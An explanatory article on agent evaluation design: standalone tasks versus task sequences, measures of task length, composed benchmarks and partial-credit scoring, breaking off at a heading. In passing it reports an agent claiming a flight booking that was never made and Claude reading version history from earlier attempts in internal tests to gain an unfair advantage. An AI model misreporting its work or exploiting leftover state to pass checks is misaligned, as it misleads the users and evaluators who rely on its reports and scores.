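# Long task sequences and standalone tasks in evaluating AI agents

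## What are standalone tasks and task sequences, and what does each record?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and acts on an environment over many turns instead of answering once. Most agent evaluations use standalone tasks, where the agent starts each task fresh and a grader scores each one separately. Others use a task sequence, in which the agent does several tasks or stages in order without a reset in between. The same agent can perform quite differently under the two designs, because in a sequence it has to continue from the results of its own earlier work.

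### The parts of an evaluation

The environment is whatever the agent can act on, such as a copy of a software project, a simulated phone or a shop's website. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, manages the history of the run and enforces limits. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together.

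An automatic grader is a program that scores the run. It may compare an answer with a stored one, run tests on code, or inspect the environment. Inspection matters because an agent's own report is weak evidence. For example, a flight-booking agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Graders can also be faulty. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests agents on reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

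Every run also has a budget, which may count turns, time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an agent manages up to four online stores through a simulated year. The harness stops the run after 4,000 turns, or earlier if the model goes three turns without using a tool. Almost every tool call uses part of a simulated 600-minute working day. Checking the bank balance takes 10 minutes, and opening a store takes 60. Once the transcript reaches 120,000 tokens, the harness deletes the oldest exchanges to free about 60,000. The agent can keep up to 20 notes in a separate memory store, which the deletions do not affect. Changing any of these settings could change the same model's score.

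### One standalone task, from fresh start to grade

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 standalone tasks built from bug reports and feature requests in 12 public Python projects. The model receives the text of a report and the project's code as it was before human developers addressed the report. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. In 2023, models wrote the patch in a single answer, using a few retrieved files. Current agents open files, run commands and edit until they stop or run out of budget.

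The grader then installs another clean copy of the project, adds the tests the human developers wrote for their own fix, applies the patch and runs the tests. The task counts as solved only if the tests the fix was meant to make pass now do so and the tests that passed before still pass. Before the next task from the same project, version-control software removes every change. Only the transcript and one outcome, solved or unsolved, remain. Because a model's behavior varies from run to run, evaluators often repeat a task and report the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) or that all k do (pass^k).

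### What carries over in a sequence

In a task sequence, some or all of what the agent leaves behind after one task carries over to the next. In the main setting of *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark of chained bug reports, the agent works through one project's bugs in a single container (an isolated software environment), which is not reset between bugs. Its fix for the third bug therefore builds on whatever it did about the first two. The grader still checks each bug, so the run produces a series of outcomes, and all but the first may depend on the agent's earlier work.

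Four things can persist from one task to the next: files, environment state, conversation history and memory. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) describes a file that persisted, a script that an agent wrote to fetch a user's contacts ten at a time and stop at 130 records. The script stayed in the agent's home directory, and the agent reused it in later tasks with the same limit. Environment state is the condition of the world the agent acts on, such as messages sent, appointments moved and the current code of the project. Conversation history is the text of the earlier tasks, which stays in the model's context until the harness shortens or summarizes it. Memory consists of notes that the agent stores outside the conversation and can look up later.

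A designer can keep some of these and reset others. *ChainSWE* uses three modes to separate their effects. In the first, the container returns to the original code before each bug and then receives the human developers' fixes for all the earlier bugs, so the agent never works on top of its own patches. The second keeps the agent's code but opens a new conversation for every bug. In the third, both code and conversation persist. Comparing the first and second modes shows how much inheriting its own code hurts the agent's performance, and comparing the second and third shows the effect of keeping the conversation.

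### Three designs

Agent evaluations differ in what persists between tasks and in whether later tasks depend on earlier ones. These two choices give the three designs used in most of the literature: standalone tasks, dependent sequences, and unrelated tasks in one session.

In a dependent sequence, later tasks build on earlier ones. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), agents develop a software project through a series of milestones, each of which becomes available only when the agent has completed the milestones it depends on. The agent's changes persist throughout, but grading uses separate snapshots of the code. Fan and colleagues' simulated year is also a dependent sequence, although it has no list of tasks, because the stock an agent buys in March limits what it can sell in April. The main score is the total assets at the end of December. They call such work "continuing", in contrast to "episodic"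 work, which ends when the agent reaches a goal.

The third design puts unrelated tasks into one session. "Unrelated" means only that an agent could solve each task without the others. The tasks may still share a phone or a code project, so a mistaken deletion in one can spoil another. Froger and colleagues took two existing benchmarks, left the tasks and graders unchanged, and had agents solve up to 40 tasks in a row. *Beyond Compaction* (2026), a study of a method for pruning long conversations, ran entire benchmark suites this way, including the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench 2.0.

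This design is useful because every task in the session has an exact match among the standalone runs. Froger and colleagues argue that dependent coding sequences rule out such a pairing because each outcome depends on the agent's earlier patches. That seems slightly too strong, since the first mode of *ChainSWE* provides a standalone counterpart for every bug. But the counterpart starts from different code, so the comparison reflects both the bug and the code the agent inherited.

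### Twelve tasks under each design

Suppose an agent has to build a lending system for a library in twelve tasks: database, catalogue, search page, member accounts, login, borrowing, returns, reservations, reminders, fines, reports and backups. To run the tasks separately, the evaluators prepare a checkpoint for each one, a state in which all the earlier work has been done correctly. Agent A fails the login task and passes the other eleven. Agent B fails the login task and every task after it. The separate runs record twelve outcomes for each agent, giving Agent A a score of 11 and Agent B a score of 4.

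When the same tasks are run as a strict chain, the run ends at the first failure. Both agents pass four tasks and fail the fifth, so their records are identical and the last seven tasks are blank. Those blanks are not failures, since neither agent attempted the tasks. An evaluator may still award partial credit for the first four. Repeated runs fill the blanks slowly. If agent A always passed the first four tasks but got the login right in only one run out of ten, a hundred runs would give about ten attempts at the borrowing task.

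Separate runs can also miss faults. Agent C passes all twelve tasks when each starts from a prepared checkpoint. In the chain, its login passes the login tests but stores member numbers in a format that its code for fines cannot read, and the run ends at the tenth task. This fault does not appear in the separate runs because the evaluators had replaced agent C's login with their own before the tenth task.

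As a compromise, *ChainSWE* lets a chain continue after a failed bug fix, because later fixes may still succeed. Agent A would then have twelve outcomes, but if it failed the reservations task, it would be hard to tell whether the task was difficult or the broken login had blocked it. Another compromise is to restore correct code before each task and keep only the conversation and the agent's own files. Froger and colleagues do this with SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks in the style of SWE-bench.

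| How agent A does the twelve tasks | Code at the start of task 8 | Conversation at the start of task 8 | Outcomes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | Correct code for tasks 1–7 | Empty | 12 |
| Strict chain | Task not reached | Task not reached | 5 (four passes, one failure) |
| Chain that continues after a failure | The agent's own, with the faulty login | Empty or kept, as the designer chooses | 12, the last 7 on faulty code |
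| One session, correct code restored each time | Correct code for tasks 1–7 | Tasks 1–7, perhaps in summary | 12 |

### Why early benchmarks reset between tasks

A reset restores a clean environment and an empty history before the next task. Early benchmarks relied on resets largely for practical reasons. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions for general-purpose assistants, each with one short correct answer. One question is about the number of people enrolled in a particular clinical trial, and the answer is 90. Grading only requires checking for a near-exact match. The designers wanted grading that was simple, fast and factual, and scores that depended little on how each laboratory set up the test. Such tests are also cheap. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested a range of agents on 165 of these questions, and one agent using OpenAI's small model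 o4-mini answered 58.2% correctly for $73 in total. Standalone tasks can also run in parallel on many machines, whereas the tasks in a sequence have to run in order.

Resets also make runs repeatable. *WebArena* (2023) tests agents on working copies of a shop, a forum and other websites, where a task may involve creating a user or deleting a post. Each site is a self-contained package, so the evaluator can replace a used copy with a new one in a few seconds to a minute. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) automates that step, so if one agent rewrites a user's profile, the next agent sees the original.

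Without a reset between runs, an agent's score can be too low or too high. According to Anthropic, leftover files or exhausted computing resources can make several runs fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. In some of the company's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from previous attempts.

Sequences also had little to offer in 2023 because models failed most individual tasks. The best model in the original SWE-bench experiments, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks in the standard setting, so a strict chain of such tasks would have ended at the first one about 98 times in 100. Models have since passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a selection from the same benchmark. At that level, a chain would usually continue past the first task and provide far more information.

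The other reason for testing agents on task sequences is the way people now use them. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex, and personal agents such as OpenClaw, work on one task after another while conversation, files and notes accumulate. Froger and colleagues argue that a reset discards the state whose use or misuse determines how well such an agent performs. New benchmarks still use resets, however. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, keeps a separate state for each run on its simulated websites so that several agents can use the same site at once without interfering with one another.

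### Forecasting and diagnosing

Which design is better depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two purposes of evaluation. One is to forecast whether the complete system, with its real tools and budget, will get the work done, and for this the test should resemble the work. The other is to diagnose why an agent fails, which requires states that can be replayed and comparisons that change one thing at a time.

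For the library, the forecast is the share of uninterrupted runs that end with a working lending system. The team that maintains the agent instead needs the twelve separate outcomes, which show that agent A has trouble only with the login, and agent B with the login and every task after it. These outcomes locate the fault but don't explain it. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* lists possible causes that an overall score seldom distinguishes: the model may have been overconfident about an ambiguous request, forgotten to run the tests before submitting, or invented a command option that does not exist.

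Standalone tasks and sequences can each be used for both forecasting and diagnosis. Standalone scores are useful forecasts for someone who hands an agent one isolated bug at a time. The time horizon, a widely cited forecasting measure, is also based on standalone tasks. It expresses an agent's ability as the length, in human working time, of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate. A sequence can be used for diagnosis when there are matched separate runs to compare it with. Peng and colleagues object to the common shortcut of taking a low score on long work as evidence of a particular weakness in the agent. If an agent finishes the lending system in one run out of ten, the library can plan around that figure, but the agent's developers can't tell from it whether the failures come from one hard task, a cluttered conversation, or the number of things that all had to go right.

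## What makes a task long, and how are sequences built?

The library's lending system took twelve tasks, but counting tasks is only one way to measure the length of the work. Peng and colleagues list five quantities that researchers call length: the fewest actions that would complete the job, the number of stages a grader can check separately, the depth of the dependency chain, the duration of the agent's run, and the amount of history the model can see. Human working time, the unit of the time horizon, is a sixth. These usually rise together in real projects, but a benchmark can raise one and leave the rest almost unchanged, so two "long" benchmarks may have little in common.

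### Six kinds of length

Peng and colleagues want benchmarks to report two of these numbers. Work exposure is the number of required stages that a grader can check separately. Dependency depth is the number of stages in the longest chain where each stage depends on the one before. One hundred independent renames in a code project have a work exposure of 100 and a dependency depth of 1. A database migration may have only four stages, done in order: changing the table layout, the code that stores the data, the interface through which other programs request it, and those programs. Each stage depends on the one before, so its exposure and depth are both 4. A mistake in the table layout can spoil every later stage, while a botched rename leaves the other 99 intact.

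The lending system has a work exposure of 12. If fines depend on returns, returns on borrowing, borrowing on login, login on member accounts, and accounts on the database, its depth is 6. A strict chain still runs all twelve tasks one after another, but only because the evaluator chose that order. Both numbers depend on how the evaluator divides the work. Splitting the login task into two checkable stages would raise the exposure to 13 and the depth to 7 without adding any work.

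*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions needed to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of 8. An agent that keeps repeating a failed click may take fifty actions on a short task, but this doesn't change the task's intrinsic horizon. To find the intrinsic horizon, evaluators need an expert demonstration, a program that solves the task, or a formal description of it. The number also depends on the tools available, since a single shell command might rename a hundred files.

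The number of turns in a task also doesn't determine how much of its history the agent can still see. In Fan and colleagues' simulated year of trading, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 2,628 turns, and the harness deleted nearly 19 context windows' worth of its old conversation. GPT-5.5 took half as many turns but lost 28 windows' worth, because each turn added far more text.

The best-known figures based on human time come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page maintained by METR, a research organization that tests AI agents. On that page, a two-hour task is one that takes a skilled person with little prior context about two hours. Agents that complete it are typically several times faster. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR's David Rein described human time as a rough proxy for the number of actions a task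 requires, leaving aside the expertise it demands.

A task's length and its difficulty are hard to separate. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that people who can solve a simple differential equation may take no longer to do so than to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, although the equation seems harder. One of Rein's examples is finding two inputs that give the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. This takes a long time more because it requires knowledge of published attacks than because it requires many steps. Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise steadily with the time humans need. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that for software tasks it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

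### When many tasks count as one

METR counts work as a single task only if nobody could trivially split it into independent pieces. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, and searching ten million words for a few facts is not a long task either. Many people, or many copies of a model, could do either job in parallel. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

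The rule is close to a test of dependency depth, because extra workers can't finish a job faster than its longest chain of dependent steps allows. A hundred people could finish the hundred renames in the time one rename takes, but they could hardly speed up the four-stage migration.

By this test, bundling tasks together does not make one longer task, so the session of 89 Terminal Bench tasks in *Beyond Compaction* is still 89 tasks. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent on a shop's website has to report what customers think of a brush, the cost of the latest cancelled order and the cost of the latest pending order. Three people could each answer one of these questions separately.

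Bundling can still make an agent fail. In another example from Wang and colleagues, an agent has to put a laundry detergent on a wish list and look up a cancelled order. It adds the detergent, finds the order's total of $365.42, then decides it still needs to add a detergent and starts searching again. An agent with only one of the two errands could not have made this mistake. These examples illustrate kinds of failure, so they don't show how common each kind is. METR's rule describes the work correctly but doesn't predict how well a single agent will handle all of it in one conversation. A bundled benchmark tests whether an agent can keep track of many small jobs, and its scores do not belong on the same scale as scores for a day of debugging.

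### Extending a task in depth or breadth

Wang and colleagues build their benchmark, HORIZON, from short tasks in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They first check that each short task is solvable. For websites and operating systems, they keep only tasks that GPT-5-mini completed in a baseline run. They then lengthen the tasks in one of two ways.

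Depth extension inserts steps that even a perfect agent could not skip. In an operating-system task, each extension usually adds one or two permission checks, and in a database task it may add two or three filters. Breadth extension joins several independent tasks into one. The intrinsic horizon is then the sum of the separate horizons plus any coordination the combination requires:

H\* = H\*₁ + H\*₂ + … + H\*ₖ + ε

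If two shopping errands took eight actions each and together needed two extra checks, their combined intrinsic horizon would be 18 actions. Under METR's rule, only depth extension makes a task longer.

Wang and colleagues collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both models from 2025, and 36.3% succeeded. In every domain, success held steady or declined slowly as tasks were first lengthened, then dropped sharply. It fell most steeply on the robot tasks, which involve moving colored cubes. Over four increasing lengths, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4%, and Claude's from 96.3% to 25.9%, 11.1% and 3.7%. In these tasks the model wrote its entire plan in advance and a simulator then carried it out, so a cluttered history cannot explain the drop.

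Performance collapsed after very few extensions on website tasks, but after more on operating-system tasks. This comparison is weak because the extensions added different amounts of work. The researchers lengthened website tasks by adding complete errands and operating-system tasks by adding a check or two.

They also conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. A language model classified the failed runs and attributed 94.9% of robot failures, 74.9% of website failures and 36.7% of operating-system failures to planning errors. But their charts divide the failures by domain and by model, not by task length, so they show that planning errors are common but not whether their share rises as tasks get longer.

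### Composing business procedures

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, build long tasks from reusable procedures, which they call skills. A skill specifies when it applies, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and what it produces. A program that generates tasks applies one or more skills to particular objects, such as one supplier's invoices, to make a module of required work. It then connects the modules in three ways:

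- An output of one module becomes an input of another. In the finance environment, for example, the agent has to put the records from each source into a common format before it can add them up, and it can close an accounting stage only after closing the stage before.
- Modules compete for shared resources, such as repair crews, spare parts or machine time.
- A change of state can invalidate finished work. If a source issues a correction, the agent has to redo the totals that used it, but can keep the rest.

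The generator lengthens a task by adding modules. A new module may continue a chain, combine the results of several earlier modules, or reuse a result from much earlier. Liu and colleagues measure a task's size by having a rule-based program complete it and counting the tokens in the program's tool calls and the replies to them. The 1,050 tasks cover seven business environments and fall into five size bands, from at most about 65,000 tokens to about a million.

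Five models attempted every task. On average, they met 90.4% of local goals, such as a published page or an accepted booking, in the smallest size band and 46.8% in the largest. The share of runs that met every requirement fell from about 76% to 22%. Rankings also changed with task size. Qwen3.8-Flash met more local goals than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the smallest band but fewer in the largest.

Three kinds of failure grew with length:

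- Agents gave up early. Among failed runs that the agent itself ended, the share with less than a quarter of the goals met and more than half of the tool calls unused rose from 2.4% to 54.0%. The harness had asked each agent to confirm that it wanted to stop.
- Agents recovered from fewer mistakes. Within seven further checks of a failed goal, they fixed 87.9% of failures in the smallest band and 73.0% in the largest.
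- Correct calculations failed at the next step. In the social-media environment, agents copied a script's output accurately, but the receiving operation rejected it 3.4% of the time in the smallest band and 16.5% in the largest. Most rejections concerned requirements about earlier sources or current limits on audiences.

Because the agents stopped early, a low score on the largest tasks partly reflects work they never attempted rather than work they attempted and got wrong.

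Work and depth grew at very different rates in the seven environments. The table compares the smallest and largest bands in five of them and averages success over the five models.

| Environment | Items of work | Successive layers | Runs meeting every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 6–10 → 52–105 pages | 2–4 → 18–35 | 93% → 47% |
| Social media | 9 → 90–111 posts | 2 → 10–13 | 88% → 51% |
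| Finance | 24–64 → 480–1,152 work packages | 4 → 24 | 59% → 12% |
| Research | 15–21 → 365–395 source works | 3 → 5–6 | 67% → 0% |
| Factory | 12–14 → 140–272 orders | 2 → 4–5 | 55% → 0% |

The document tasks had the most layers, yet agents completed almost half of the largest ones. No agent completed a large research or factory task, although those had at most six layers. Depth could still make tasks harder, since the environments also differ in the kind of work and the number of items. A "million-token task" can contain many layers of dependent pages or many factory orders arranged in only a few layers.

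### A year of business with no final state

A run of Fan and colleagues' E-Commerce Bench lasts one simulated year. The agent cannot finish early by doing well, but bankruptcy can end the run early. The agent starts with ¥100,000, chooses among 6,886 products and bargains with 576 suppliers, of whom 152 are fraudulent.

Later steps depend on earlier ones through money, stock and reputation. The agent pays a supplier at once, but revenue from a sale is held for nine days after shipping and then stays in a separate wallet until the agent withdraws it. In one example, an order of 40 units costs ¥2,447 and brings in its first cash on day 16. An agent goes bankrupt after ten consecutive days with a negative bank balance, so it can fail while selling at a profit. Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, before receiving any revenue.

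Eighteen models each ran the business five times. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with ¥1,431,425 on average, and Qwen3.5-Plus with about ¥1,100. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. The same model can get very different results on two long benchmarks. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol came last of five models and completed only 1.9% of the largest tasks. It ran at maximum reasoning effort in the business year and at medium effort in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, which may explain some of the difference.

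A year of experience rarely made the agents better buyers. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 orders in which an agent bought the same item again from the same honest supplier, and compared each price with the best one the agent had already obtained. Sixteen of the 18 models overpaid by more than they would have if their own prices had come in random order. Sixteen also bargained less successfully in the second half of the year, and 17 made a larger share of their deals with fraudulent suppliers late in the year than earlier.

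The clearest exception on repeat orders was Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, a model from the team that built the benchmark. Fan and colleagues suggest that agents may have lost old prices when the harness deleted the conversation, or may have used their notes too little. Note use accounted for 2.1% of tool calls. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Keeping a chain solvable and checkable

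Lengthening a task can make it impossible. Two modules may need the same crew at the same hour, or a late change may remove the only suitable part. Liu and colleagues guard against this by generating the goal and the starting state together, so that the supplies match the work. They then run a rule-based program on each task, using the same public tools the agents use, and discard any task it cannot complete. A successful run proves that there is at least one way to finish the task, but an agent may make an early choice that rules out that way.

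Their grader inspects the final state and does not require a particular order of actions, so an agent may take another route. Coding tasks are harder to grade this way. Peng and colleagues point out that a correct solution to one stage may not fit the prepared starting point of the next if the evaluators built that starting point from a different solution. They also cite an audit in which a reviewing agent disagreed with hand-written graders on 1.4% of runs and with tests inherited from the original software projects on 32.4%. In a strict chain, a check that wrongly rejects a solution ends the run.

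E-Commerce Bench avoids the question of solvability because every year of trading ends with some amount of money, but it still has to make runs repeatable. If a language model played the suppliers, prices would vary from run to run, and a persuasive agent might talk a supplier into selling at a loss. Fan and colleagues therefore use fixed rules to set every price and determine every acceptance, and use a language model only to put these decisions into words. Two runs with identical actions end with the same amount of money, although the wording, which contains some of the clues to fraud, still varies.

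### What composed tasks leave out

Benchmark builders can generate as much composed work as they like, but real projects supply a limited amount. *ChainSWE* has 304 bug reports in 100 chains, or about three per chain, and *SWE-Milestone* has 98 milestones from seven projects. By contrast, finance tasks in *SkillHorizon* contain up to 1,152 work packages.

Much of that extra work is repetitive. An office worker with a thousand similar packages to process would write a program to do it. Liu and colleagues' agents could run the scripts supplied with the skills but could not write their own, and they were limited to 32 tool calls per response. With a terminal, the agents could automate some of the work, which would reduce the measured length.

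Composed tasks also come with some of the planning already done. The document tasks list the pages to publish and include written procedures for reviewing and publishing them. Working out the stages is often a large part of a naturally long project. Peng and colleagues recommend testing each task in two versions, one that reveals the stages and one that gives only the goal.

Problems also arise in different ways. In the logistics environment, the generator plans a carrier's withdrawal before the run begins. In METR's debugging example, the agent's last repair causes the next problem. E-Commerce Bench is closer to METR's example, because an agent that overbuys in January causes its own cash shortage.

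In return, composition gives researchers the control to build matched sets of tasks, which rarely occur in natural projects. Peng and colleagues propose building a set of independent repairs and a four-stage migration, with the repairs as hard as the migration stages when the agent attempts each one separately. If there are also four repairs, any difference in success between the two sets would reflect how the migration stages depend on one another.

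## How is a run scored when it stops partway?

Long runs often end with the work only partly done, as in the largest of Liu and colleagues' business tasks. How evaluators score such runs can determine which agent looks better.

### Two agents, four scores

Suppose agents D and E each make one attempt at the library's lending system. The run continues after a failed task, and the evaluators grade all twelve tasks at the end. Agent D completes the first six, from the database to borrowing, and then runs out of time. Agent E's search page doesn't work, but it completes the other eleven tasks. The evaluators can score these runs in four ways:

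- All or nothing gives 1 to a run that passes every task and 0 to any other.
- Counting to the first failure gives the number of tasks passed before the first one that fails.
- Weighted partial credit assigns points to each task and gives the share earned. Here borrowing and returns carry 2 points each and the other ten tasks 1 point each, which makes 14.
- A continuous score of the final state measures how well the finished product works. Here the evaluators replay 200 requests from an ordinary day at the library: 120 searches, 40 loans and 40 requests of other kinds.

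| Score | Agent D | Agent E | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Tasks before the first failure | 6 | 2 | D |
| Weighted partial credit | 7 of 14 points (50%) | 13 of 14 points (93%) | E |
| Requests handled by the final system | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | D |

Each ranking depends on a choice the evaluators made. If the search page had come last in the list, agent E would have scored 11 on the second measure for the same work. If the search page were worth 8 points, agent D would lead on partial credit by 14 points to 13. On a day with few searches, agent E's system would handle more requests than agent D's.

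### Counting to the first failure

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) tests models that control a simulated robot arm by counting the instructions they complete before the first failure. The arm stands at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, two light controls and three colored blocks. Each of the 1,000 chains has five instructions, such as opening the drawer, pushing a block into it, picking the block up again, stacking it and closing the drawer. The robot gets the next instruction only after carrying out the current one, and the desk stays as the robot left it.

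The best model in 2021 carried out the first instruction in 48.9% of chains, the first two in 12.9%, three in 2.6%, four in 0.5% and all five in 0.08%. Later papers add up the five shares to get the average number of instructions completed in a row:

average = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + P₅

Pₖ is the share of chains in which the robot completed at least k instructions. A chain that stops after three instructions counts toward P₁, P₂ and P₃, so it scores 3. The 2021 model completed an average of about 0.65 instructions per chain.

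The best models are now close to the maximum of 5. The model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) averaged 4.80 and completed 91.8% of chains. However, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* that such scores depend partly on the official test always putting the blocks in the same positions. When they varied the positions within the range used in training, the average of one strong model, X-VLA, fell from 4.17 to 3.14. Two older models also did worse.

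The average also doesn't show where chains end. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) completed 57.1% of chains and failed at the first instruction in 11.1%, though its average of 3.625 might suggest that it usually fails on the fourth.

### Points for parts of a task

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) introduced partial credit because most of its tasks were too hard for the agents of 2024. The 40 tasks come from hacking competitions, where a team exploits a weakness in a system to find a secret string, the flag. Without guidance, no agent solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, and the hardest task had taken almost 25 hours. To give partial credit, *Cybench* divides the tasks into subtasks, a series of questions that lead to the flag.

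They report whether an agent finds the flag alone, whether it finds the flag after working through the questions, and what share of the questions it answers correctly. A different model led on each score:

| Model | Flag found alone | Flag found after the questions | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

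The differences in the first two columns are small. Each model had one attempt at each task, so the gap between 17.5% and 12.5% is two tasks.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, combined partial and full completion in one formula. Their 175 tasks take place in a simulated software company, where a language model plays the agent's colleagues. Each task has several graded stages, and the more important stages carry more points. The score for a task is:

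score = ½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ × F

F is 1 if the agent passes every stage and 0 otherwise, so an incomplete task always scores below 0.5. Agent D would get 25% and agent E 46%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of tasks and scored 39.3%. The formula implies that it earned, on average, about 48% of the points across all tasks and about 26% on the tasks it didn't complete.

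The *Cybench* scores come from 2024 models, and the best score on *TheAgentCompany* comes from a 2025 model. Newer models have replaced them, so the figures illustrate how the scores differ but don't show what agents can do now.

Partial credit also depends on how evaluators group the checks. Suppose a task has two stages, one with a single check and one with nine, and the agent fails one of the nine. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, defines four scores. For this run, the all-or-nothing score would be 0%, the share of stages passed in full 50%, the average share of checks passed per stage 94%, and the share of all checks passed 90%.

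### Dense grading in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines partial credit with continuous scores. Agents use a command line to work on 46 tasks in nine categories, including software engineering, scientific computing and games. In many tasks, the agent has to find and repair faults deliberately introduced into a project, such as a program that should count cells in microscope images.

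When the run ends, a grading program gives each part of the task a score rₖ between 0 and 1, then combines the scores using weights wₖ:

R = Σ wₖrₖ ÷ Σ wₖ

Some parts are pass or fail, such as whether a service responds. Others use a sliding scale, so a reproduced measurement loses credit as its error grows. In a game, the score may be the share of levels won. Agents can see a few simple checks, but most of the credit comes from hidden cases with harder inputs, such as rotated images or renamed data fields. The builders' solution must score 1.0 on all the hidden cases.

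Seventeen models made 782 runs. Only 50 reached an R of 0.95, the threshold for a pass, while 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 made some progress that would have counted for nothing under all-or-nothing grading. Grok 4.5 did best, with an average R of 0.51. It passed 13 of the 46 tasks (28.3%) and completed 9 perfectly (19.6%). Ten models completed no task perfectly, so only partial credit could separate them. Pass thresholds vary between benchmarks, and *AgencyBench* (2026) counts a task as passed at 60% of the available score.

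*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repairs faults in the original tasks, adds 31 more and doubles the time limit to three hours. In 30 of the new tasks, the agent has to reproduce the behavior of a scientific or engineering program without seeing its code. Li and colleagues ran the program on several scenarios, gave the agent the results of six and kept the results of three for the grader. The grader's findings determine partial credit on a six-stage ladder.

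On these 30 tasks, runs averaged 0.221 when only full success counted and 0.653 on the ladder. Many failed runs therefore produced something useful. But the size of the gap also depends on how much credit the lower stages give, so 0.653 doesn't mean agents did 65% of the work. Across all 77 tasks, GPT-6 Astra led with an average R of 0.69. It passed 37 tasks (48.1%) and completed 33 perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.67 and passed 32.

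The new version also grades the work every 30 minutes. In 65 runs, the final R was more than 0.05 below its level at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where a late move can undo earlier progress. A score based only on the final state doesn't count progress the agent made and then lost.

### What an early failure hides

If a run ends at the first failure, evaluators learn little about the later stages. In the 2021 CALVIN test, about 489 of the 1,000 chains reached the second instruction, 129 the third, 26 the fourth and 5 the fifth. Performance on the fifth instruction could therefore be measured on only about five attempts. Those five were also not a random sample, because chains that begin with easy instructions are more likely to get that far.

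Evaluators can avoid counting an unattempted stage as a failure. *OSWorld 2.0* analyzes ten kinds of challenge, such as an email that changes the task midway, and labels each challenge in a run as handled, blocked or untested. A challenge is untested if, for example, the run failed earlier for another reason.

Evaluators can learn more by starting the agent from a checkpoint at a later stage, but the score then measures how well it does that stage when all the earlier work is correct. They can multiply these stage scores to estimate full success, but the prepared state may contain clues. For example, *CALVIN* includes a separate test that starts each task from the first moment of a human demonstration, when the robot arm's position may reveal what comes next. Mees and colleagues therefore start every chain of tasks with the arm in a neutral position. They found that performance depended strongly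 on where the arm began.

When an agent gets a hint, its score measures how well it does with help. In one *Cybench* task, GPT-4o failed to identify the file containing a certain weakness, which was the second of five questions. The third question included the file's name, and GPT-4o answered that question and the last two correctly, including the one that required the flag. It scored four out of five on the questions and full marks for finding the flag, although it had missed a step that it might have needed to find the flag alone. Guided agents could also take five turns per question, or 25 for this task, compared with 15 for an unguided attempt.

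The harness can also help the agent. In *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a separate system diagnoses a failed CALVIN instruction and may give the robot a recovery instruction. All three robot models completed more instructions this way, but the score reflects the robot model and its helper together. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, when an agent announces that it has finished, the harness grades the work and resumes the run if the work falls short. In runs it failed to solve, GPT-6 Astra made this announcement 24 times on average. In the first version, agents could end their runs too early, and 14 runs with an R of at least 0.75 ended this way. This difference and the longer time limit make scores from the two versions hard to compare, even on the original tasks.

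Evaluators can also skip a failed stage. If they supply the correct result for that stage, the next one effectively starts from a checkpoint. If they leave the fault in place, as *ChainSWE* does, the cause of a later failure is unclear, as with agent A's broken login.

### Objections to partial credit

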